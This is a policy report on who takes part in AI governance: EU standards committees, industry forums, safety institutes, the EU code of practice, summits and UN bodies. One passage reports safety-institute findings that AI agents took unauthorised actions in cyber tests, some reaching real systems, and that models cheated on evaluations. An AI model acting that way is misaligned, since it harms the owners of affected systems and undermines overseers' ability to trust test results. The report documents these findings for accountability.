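The two committees also need different kinds of text. A standard can help prove compliance with the AI Act only if it contains firm requirements, whereas an international standard can consist of recommendations. An anonymous expert active in both committees said that lobbying by technology companies often limited ISO/IEC standards to recommendations because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". A less cynical explanation could be that countries with very different laws find it easier to agree on advice.

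### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best test of corporate influence so far concerns quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. SC 42 already had an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. If JTC 21 had adopted it for this purpose, companies that already followed it would have had little more to do.

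An anonymous expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the SC 42 standard. The Observatory also found that a Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was the editor for the same item at JTC 21. Her two roles are consistent with the expert's account, but they do not show what Microsoft argued for. The main evidence that companies led the campaign is therefore one unnamed person's account.

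Opponents said the standard had a different purpose. Hallensleben explained that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. The Commission found a further problem in the definition of risk, which covers risks to the organisation in the ISO standard but risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act. The anonymous expert said that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights, and that nobody at SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

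JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and change whatever did not fit the Act. The Observatory says the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission then ruled 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. JTC 21 also put 42001 forward for adoption as an ordinary European standard, which companies could still use but which would not give them the presumption of conformity.

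Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 wrote a text in a forum that suited them and then took it to another whose decisions had legal force, as developing countries had done in the dispute over patents on medicines. The strategy failed here because the European Commission controls the last step and could compare the text with the law. Companies did not get the result they reportedly wanted, despite their large presence on both committees.

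Large companies may still have benefited if some of 42001's wording survived the line-by-line review. A comparison of the two published texts would show how much did. The delay may also have helped them, because companies without a finished standard have to work out for themselves how to comply, which is easier for a firm with a large legal department than for a small one. Some interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling to keep the work at the global level, but they offered no direct evidence.

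### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint on 16 July 2025 with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

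The Observatory argued that the process of writing harmonised standards should be open, as well as the standards themselves. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest in reading them overrode the usual grounds for keeping them private.

The European Commission (2025) told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how the organisations produced them, although it could refuse to endorse the result. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and asked how this fitted with the court's view that the Commission must monitor the work in detail. The Commission replied that it accepted the duty to monitor, but argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the public has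 no equivalent right to drafts and minutes. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The Commission said it had nothing to disclose about the members' employers. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not where the expert works. The Observatory asked for this information in May 2025, and the Commission refused in August, when the complaint was already with the Ombudsman. The Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

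The confidentiality rules are somewhat narrower than the Observatory suggests. Its report quotes a code of conduct that commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". In the full sentence, this applies only when participants use information that is not in the official minutes and the other person has not consented. Even so, an anonymous member from a non-profit understood the rules to forbid any discussion of who was on the committee, and such a broad interpretation can keep the membership secret whatever the exact wording.

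CEN and CENELEC replied that they had told the public more about JTC 21 than was customary. The committee has a website, and its newsletter had about 500 subscribers. In 2024 Hallensleben published an overview of all its projects, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. These sources show what the committee is working on, but not who is asking for which changes.

In a letter dated 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and tried to include more groups (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The court had not decided whether the public interest also covered agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She still had questions about transparency, including whether the Commission had legal means to demand more of it, and asked for a meeting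 before 16 June.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), gives three main reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the organisations more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office's news release two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

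The Ombudsman's decision concerns the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. It does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that either count of its members is right. Her reasoning also relies heavily on the Commission's review at the end of the process. The 42001 dispute suggests that this review can stop an unsuitable text, at least when the text plainly conflicts with the law. The review may be less effective against a merely weak requirement, because the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that satisfies the Act.

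### The state of the standards in 2026

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That year, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the Commission was pressing for the "long-overdue" standards and that only the one on quality management had reached public enquiry. That draft failed in January 2026, and JTC 21 revised it. Luxembourg's data sheet listed the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published by July.

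Most of the other standards that companies need were still drafts in July 2026, including those on risk management, bias, data quality, cybersecurity, human oversight and conformity assessment. A group that joined JTC 21 then had missed the argument over quality management but could still hope to influence most of the rest. It would have had to move quickly on risk management, because the working group had finished that draft in December 2025.

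In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal and was considering guidance to fill the gap. Such guidance would shift some of the work from a committee of outside experts to officials, so companies and non-profits would have to lobby the Commission instead.

### How far OpenAI and Anthropic take part

Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google appear most often in the evidence. All are large technology companies, and Google also runs a large AI lab.

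Corporate Europe Observatory names neither OpenAI nor Anthropic in its account of JTC 21, the national committees or SC 42. This is only weak evidence that they do not take part. The Observatory found 143 people, but the Commission put the total at more than 200, and the account does not name every employer. A lab could also have joined since January 2025 or hired a consultant.

Labs that mainly sell general-purpose models have less reason to attend than IBM or Microsoft, because the standards the Commission requested cover high-risk systems and a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. The labs still have an indirect interest, since a company may build a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, on a lab's model. If the data quality standard requires that company to document how the model was trained, the company will have to ask the lab.

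## Safety institutes, industry forums and the EU code of practice

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the record of Europe's standards committees. They appear much more often in forums that deal directly with the most capable models, such as industry associations, government testing programmes and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Who can take part in these forums depends less on staff and money than on eligibility. Even a rich non-profit could not join most of them as a full participant, because it doesn't build the models.

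### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

By June 2025 Amazon and Meta had joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page fall into three groups:

- A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must acknowledge in public that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also show that its internal reviews can delay or stop a release.
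- It must take part in the Forum's workshops and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

Universities, auditing firms and consumer groups fail the Frontier Model Forum's capability test, whatever they could pay. For developers, the test is less strict than it sounds. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model already in wide use for at least 12 months. The British AI Security Institute's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes a 2026 finding that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. If the same holds for other abilities, their Chinese developers would meet the definition, though they might not want to join or be able to satisfy the safety criteria.

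Representatives of the member companies sit on the Forum's board, so existing members presumably have a say when a competitor applies. The safety criteria may still do some good, since a company has to publish guidelines before it can join, but the criteria do not specify how strict those guidelines must be.

Members' fees pay for the Forum's work. In March 2026, its website listed workstreams on biology, cyber attacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and "frontier frameworks", the documents in which a developer explains how it will test its models and when it will hold one back. The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports, runs a fund for safety research and arranges for members to share information. It says it does not lobby, but it publishes comments on government proposals. American law generally does not count such comments as lobbying when a group submits them to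 a public consultation.

One of the Forum's stated aims is to support the development of standards. Its work on frameworks is useful in Europe because the EU's code of practice requires signatories with the riskiest models to write such a framework. Six companies that have already agreed on terms and methods can offer regulators a worked-out approach. This is a plausible route for influence, but nobody seems to have traced specific wording from a Forum report into the code.

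Outsiders have little say in what the Forum publishes. It promises to share information with governments, universities and civil society, and anyone can read the finished reports. Its website menu has no section for outside comments on the Forum's proposals, though it has one for the Forum's comments on proposals by others.

### A wider association and a narrower plan

The Agentic AI Foundation, which is responsible for the Model Context Protocol, has a very different membership. It had 247 members in August 2026 and 305 by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). The foundation's announcement gave the number of new members as both 58 and 60. New Gold members include Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

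A bank or a charity can join this foundation but not the Frontier Model Forum. However, a few industry representatives make the foundation's main decisions, and a new member gets much less influence than the long membership list suggests. The two bodies also do different work. Hundreds of firms use agent protocols and have practical reasons to join the foundation. Far fewer could give the Forum information on whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon.

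Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a third industry body, which may be more exclusive than the other two. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies' work on it, and traced the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised a report by the technology news site The Information that gave that tentative name and a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The authority would write rules on pre-release testing and on how developers report safety incidents, and would set the qualifications for outside auditors of labs.

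The plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But brokers have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The labs' authority would have no government oversight, and as of late September nobody had said how it would enforce anything. The companies first wanted federal oversight, and a draft executive order would have provided for it, but the order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

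According to a Chinese summary of the same report (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the planners had not settled who could join. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the authority would itself set the criteria for which models need evaluating. The summary also reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, and that open-model developers will be unable to help write standards that could later apply to them.

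The candidates for scientific adviser show how few people have the right expertise. They included Beth Barnes, who runs the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the American government's testing centre. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new one.

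### What a lab agrees to when a government tests its model

Safety institutes also choose their participants, but testing agreements in Britain and the United States are voluntary, so labs can decide whether to take part. The American centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

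Under these agreements, government staff can test a model before and after its public release. For national security work, developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse to help with a cyber attack, and evaluators then learn little about whether it could carry one out. Evaluators from several agencies can take part, and some testing happens on classified systems. If they find a problem, the agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to act.

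Some kinds of testing depend on the lab's consent much more than others:

| What the institute wants to examine | Does it need the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|
| A model before release | Yes |
| A version without safeguards | Yes, unless the weights are public |
| A company's internal monitoring systems | Yes |
| A released model that anyone can pay to use | Much less, though the developer controls the accounts |
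| A model whose weights anyone can download | No |

The British and American institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and the British institute has tested other open models in the same way. Only developers that keep their model weights private can refuse such an evaluation, so the labs with the most to disclose before a release have the most control over what a government sees.

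### The international network of institutes

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

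The new name is accurate. The network mostly works on how to test models, and it leaves each government to decide what to do about the results. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, with companies and civil society organisations also present, and completed their first joint guidance. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance tells third-party evaluators how to:

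- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- run and score tests so that the results are comparable;
- get a model to show the full extent of its abilities;
- keep logs and track down errors.

If evaluators make little effort to draw out a model's abilities, a dangerous model can look harmless. If an industry authority were to certify auditors, it might also use the guidance, and a text that ten members wrote for general use would then help decide who may audit a lab.

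Members do not have equal influence over such texts. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST (2026) said in February that the network's early consensus reflected many of the American centre's efforts, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". NIST has reason to exaggerate its success, but the guidance's reliance on its document supports the claim. Smaller institutes can still contribute. France's institute wrote about what evaluators should test first when time, computing power and access are short, a problem it probably knows better than the American centre does.

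### Independent experts or dependent guests

Supporters of the institutes argue that governments used to depend on companies for almost everything they knew about advanced models, and that the institutes have changed this. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had a little over 30 in May 2024. A ministry with that many specialists can question a company's explanation of its own test results, which few other ministries can do.

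The institute's publications suggest some independence. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. It had already reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It also disclosed its own failure in July, when agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions during 122 cyber tests, and some of those actions reached real systems (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). The institute relies on both companies for access, but neither is likely to have chosen these subjects.

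Outsiders see only what an institute publishes, so they can't tell whether it dropped a test because a lab objected, or softened a conclusion to keep a good relationship. Some secrecy is legitimate, such as withholding instructions from people who want to build weapons, but it makes improper secrecy even harder to notice. Staff recruited from the labs know where to look for problems, but they may also share their old colleagues' assumptions or hope to return.

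The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, accepts that the AI Security Institute has excellent technical staff but objects that it depends on voluntary cooperation and has no connection to any regulator that could act on its findings. The group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute has argued against making the AI Security Institute itself a regulator, saying this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Parliament could satisfy both groups by creating a separate regulator that uses the AI Security Institute's tests. In August 2026 the minister for AI defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation.

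The American centre has had more trouble with its own government than with the labs. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The director who took office in April lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Britain's institute has also moved closer to the head of government, into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet,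 Computer Weekly reported in July.

Funding is another weakness in the United States. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, three times the centre's budget for those months. OpenAI has asked for the centre to get more funding. Some of those planning the labs' standards authority think the centre lacks the resources for the testing that new models require, and want to add tests of their own.

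Lawmakers and the White House have tried to make the arrangement more durable. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would establish the centre in law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so people outside the process could not comment on the rules or check whether a company had followed them.

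### How the EU code was drafted

The EU code of practice began with much wider participation. The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. The code explains how a developer can meet them. It is voluntary, and independent experts wrote it in five main steps:

1. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups, which held their opening plenary in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations from industry, civil society and universities signed up.
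2. The experts published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025.
3. After each draft, participants sent written comments and attended meetings of the working groups. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts.
4. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the original deadline.
5. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's governments, confirmed that the code was adequate.

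Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process through interviews and companies' lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, Euronews reported. Their main advantage was having separate workshops. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. People in a small workshop can explain their concerns, hear the reply and suggest different wording, which is hard to do in a meeting of several hundred.

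The Commission had announced the workshops in advance and promised to give all participants the minutes. It reasoned that the code was mainly addressed to model developers, who would have to carry it out. This is a fair reason to consult developers closely, since a rule that no company can follow protects nobody, but it does not explain why the people whom the code protects needed less time with the drafters. When the final text came out, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network, which quoted her statement.

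Access may have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks. The American government had already sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. The two campaign groups had published their investigation in April, too early to cover those weeks. In June they prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

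### Three provisions from first draft to final text

Unequal access is a reason to suspect unequal influence, and the successive drafts allow a partial check. Three of the disputed provisions developed as follows:

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | One of the systemic risks that developers must address | On a list of additional risks to consider | Not among the four risks that developers must always assess, but fundamental rights are among the areas they must consider |
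| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Independent experts assess risks where appropriate | Required before release, unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Required, unless the model is as safe as an earlier one or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Copyright in data obtained from others | Developers check the supplier's compliance | Developers make reasonable efforts to find out how the data was collected | No separate measure |

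The copyright provision changed most clearly in the companies' favour. The code no longer requires developers that buy a collection of text to ask whether the seller ignored the writers' wishes, though general copyright law still applies. The code kept, through every draft, a requirement that developers collecting data from the web follow robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell automated programs to stay away.

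Companies got part of what they wanted when the experts dropped discrimination from the main list of risks, but the experts may have done so because it did not fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a fairly simple model can also discriminate. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the third draft had made important protections optional. The final text partly met their objection by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide which risks to assess.

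Outside evaluation is the clearest case of a requirement that survived opposition. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected to it after the third draft. The experts kept it, and in one respect made it firmer than in the first draft, which had left more to the developer's judgement. The exceptions could still matter a great deal, because the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as an earlier one, and qualified evaluators are scarce. Their effect will depend largely on how often the Commission accepts developers' explanations for using them.

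The changes are consistent with the campaigners' account that companies weakened the code, but they do not show that the workshops were responsible. Companies also sent written comments, met officials and had the support of the American government. Testing the workshops' influence would require matching the minutes to the next draft and checking whether participants without special access had made the same requests. The three provisions are a small part of a long document, but they suggest that developers were better at narrowing a requirement than at removing it.

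### Who signed and who refused

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, but no presumption of conformity, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

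More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but complained that parts of the code could slow European AI and expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the rules on copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* revealed that Meta had attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper in early 2025. In July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the final text created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had been able to attend the workshops but still did not get a code it would accept. Its refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies simply dictated the text, although they did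 not all want the same thing and most of the others found the result tolerable.

### The same companies in several forums

Participation in these forums overlaps heavily. A dash in the table means that the announcements and reports described above do not name the company.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | American testing agreement | Work with the British institute | EU code, August 2025 | Planned standards authority |
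|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Yes | Yes | Signed | Founder |
| Google | Member | Yes | Yes | Signed | Founder |
| OpenAI | Member | Yes | Yes | Signed | Founder |
| Microsoft | Member | Yes | Yes | Signed | – |
| Amazon | Member | – | – | Signed | – |
| xAI | – | Yes | – | Safety chapter only | – |
| Meta | Member | – | – | Refused | – |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. Each can send the same team to explain the same test results to an institute, a working group and an industry board. Microsoft's agreements with the American and British institutes both became public on 5 May 2026. Non-profits could comment on drafts of the EU code, and some attended the network's meeting in Seoul, but none could appear in every column.

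The table understates how much influence a company can have on a forum it does not belong to. By 李's account, the White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. If so, the heads of two companies that did not found the labs' authority helped ensure that it would start without government oversight.

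## Summits and intergovernmental bodies: which governments are represented

Governments run short of staff too. A ministry with two officials working on AI could follow four forums at half a staff-year each, as in the worked example, but the officials would have no time left for domestic work. Many governments have had fewer forums to choose from, because several of the main ones did not include them.

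### Seven countries in every initiative and 118 in none

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024) compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides under the name of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, lists the seven initiatives: the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty, a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul declaration. The slides also group the 118 countries by UN region.

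| Regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Another 44 countries were party to only one or two initiatives, which leaves 31 that had joined three or more.

The first headline figure could not have been higher than seven, because the sample includes a G7 process and only the G7's members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) could be party to everything. The figure of 118 countries party to none is more informative, but it depends on which initiatives were sampled. The advisory body left out UN initiatives and said so. If it had included UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, almost every country would have been party to at least one initiative. The body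 was also recommending new UN forums, so it had a reason to emphasise how exclusive the non-UN ones were.

The count excludes regional initiatives and does not treat participation by the EU or the African Union as participation by their member countries. A country that is "party to none" was not necessarily kept out, because the OECD's principles, the G7's process and the Council of Europe's treaty all accept supporters beyond the countries that started them. Some of the 118 could have joined but did not, perhaps because their officials had no time to study the text. The advisory body acknowledged this openness but doubted that it would bring in enough countries fast enough.

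It also predicted that its analysis would be out of date within months. Nobody seems to have repeated the full count, but the later summits allow a partial update.

### Four summits and their guest lists

| Summit | Endorsed the main declaration | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China |
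| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries at first | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | None among the leading AI powers |

Britain kept the first summit small, inviting a few dozen governments, the leading labs and a selection of universities and non-profits. More than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and experts complained in an open letter that the people AI would affect most had no real part in it.

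Companies had a more formal role in Seoul, where 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed their own safety commitments. Some non-profits attended but had no equivalent document to sign. This is partly reasonable, since only a developer can promise to test its models. But it made the labs parties to one of the summit's main results, while most of the world's governments did not attend.

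Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, about twice as many as signed the earlier ones, but the United States, home to most of the large labs, did not. According to BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration*, the statement covered preventing market concentration as well as safe and accessible AI.

Reports differ slightly on how many countries and organisations signed the New Delhi Declaration. India's technology ministry counted 88 on 21 February, and 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* lists the United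 States, the United Kingdom, China, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency) among the signatories.

If those two are the only organisations among the 91, then 89 countries endorsed the declaration. Only 75 countries had been party to any of the initiatives in the UN's sample, so at least 14 of the 118 that were party to none must have signed in New Delhi. Adding the declaration to the sample would therefore reduce that 118 to 104 or fewer. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). This figure matches the UN's count of countries party to none only by coincidence.

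A government needs very little participation capacity to sign a declaration. A minister can endorse a finished text without having sent anyone to negotiate it, so the longer list of signatories is good evidence that more governments had access but weak evidence that they had influence. Signing the New Delhi declaration also committed governments to little. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary, and the United States signed it a year after rejecting the Paris statement.

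The summits' subject matter changed as different governments took part. The Bletchley Declaration warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas the New Delhi declaration has seven pillars that include training people and broadening access to AI. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body complained that major initiatives neglected subjects that matter to under-represented regions, such as computing power and training data. The New Delhi summit paid more attention to such concerns. This may have been the joint work of developing countries, or mostly the work of India as host. Hosting is probably the surest way for a government to influence a summit, but few of the 118 could afford to do it.

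### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two new bodies come closer to including everyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly's resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, excludes UN employees, and calls for regional and gender balance.

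These rules prevent a few countries or companies from filling the panel. But with 40 seats and 193 member states, at least 153 states have no national on it. Governments that do have a national on the panel cannot tell that person what to write.

The panel can still do a lot for a small ministry by publishing a shared assessment of AI's risks, so the government doesn't need its own researchers to produce one. The experts wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and presented it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A general report can help a small staff decide which draft standards to read, but it cannot replace someone who knows which parts of a draft will cause problems at home.

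More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the Dialogue, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives about 1,500. It was published on the opening day and gives the number of delegates expected, so it may have used an early estimate or counted only official delegates. Even by the higher figure, more than 20 UN members sent nobody, although the meeting was open to all.

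The UN has kept the cost of attending the Dialogue fairly low. World leaders agreed in 2024 to hold it alongside existing UN meetings, so an official can cover two events on one trip. The next session is in New York, where nearly every government already has diplomats. But a diplomat from a small mission may have to cover both peacekeeping and AI, and will depend on the ministry at home for technical advice.

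The advisory body had suggested splitting each session of the Dialogue between governments' own approaches and contributions from others, particularly companies and civil society. Labs and charities have the same formal standing in the Dialogue, but large companies can also reach the UN in other ways that few non-profits can. During the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, Google's chief executive announced a $120 million fund for AI training, and OpenAI's chief executive held a public conversation with the UN's technology envoy.

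### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's new organisation did not yet exist in June 2026, when Guey and colleagues sorted it and 14 other bodies by entry rule, so they coded its proposed design. For each body they then scored how much it emphasises certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

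They also scored from 0 to 2 how much each one stresses closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

| Entry rule | Instruments and institutions | Orientation | Stress on closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to any state | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO); China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative; UNESCO recommendation; UN panel and dialogue | 0 to +2.0 | 2 for all four |
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI; network of safety institutes; G7 Hiroshima process; Council of Europe treaty | −1.5 to −1.0 | 1 for the Partnership, 0 for the rest |
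| Region | African Union strategy; ASEAN guide; EU AI Act | −2.0 to +1.5 | 2, 1 and 0 |
| Club | BRICS statement; Bletchley; Seoul | −1.0 to +2.0 | 2, 0 and 1 |
| Capability | OECD principles | −1.0 | 0 |

WAICO scored +2.0 and was open to any state. The only other one with a similar orientation and universal entry was China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration with no organisation behind it. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because many governments want access to AI more than rules about its risks, and no general AI organisation offered them that access without first asking about their political values.

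A weakness of the index is that it subtracts rights and safety from development, as if a body had to choose between them. The UN's panel and dialogue score zero because they stress both, but a body that stressed neither would get the same score. The finding about entry rules is more reliable, since readers can check it against each body's documents.

The record since July allows a first test of Guey and colleagues' three predictions about WAICO's membership. After the first 29 countries signed the founding agreement, eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, lists all 37: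 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

The first prediction, that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries that Western-led bodies had left out, holds up well. Only six African states had been party to anything in the UN's sample, so at least seven of WAICO's 13 African members had not been. No G7 country has joined.

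The second was that WAICO would set no political test for entry, and SESEC reports that WAICO claims to admit any state. The third was that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Of the 37, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were in the Partnership when it merged with the OECD's programme in 2024.

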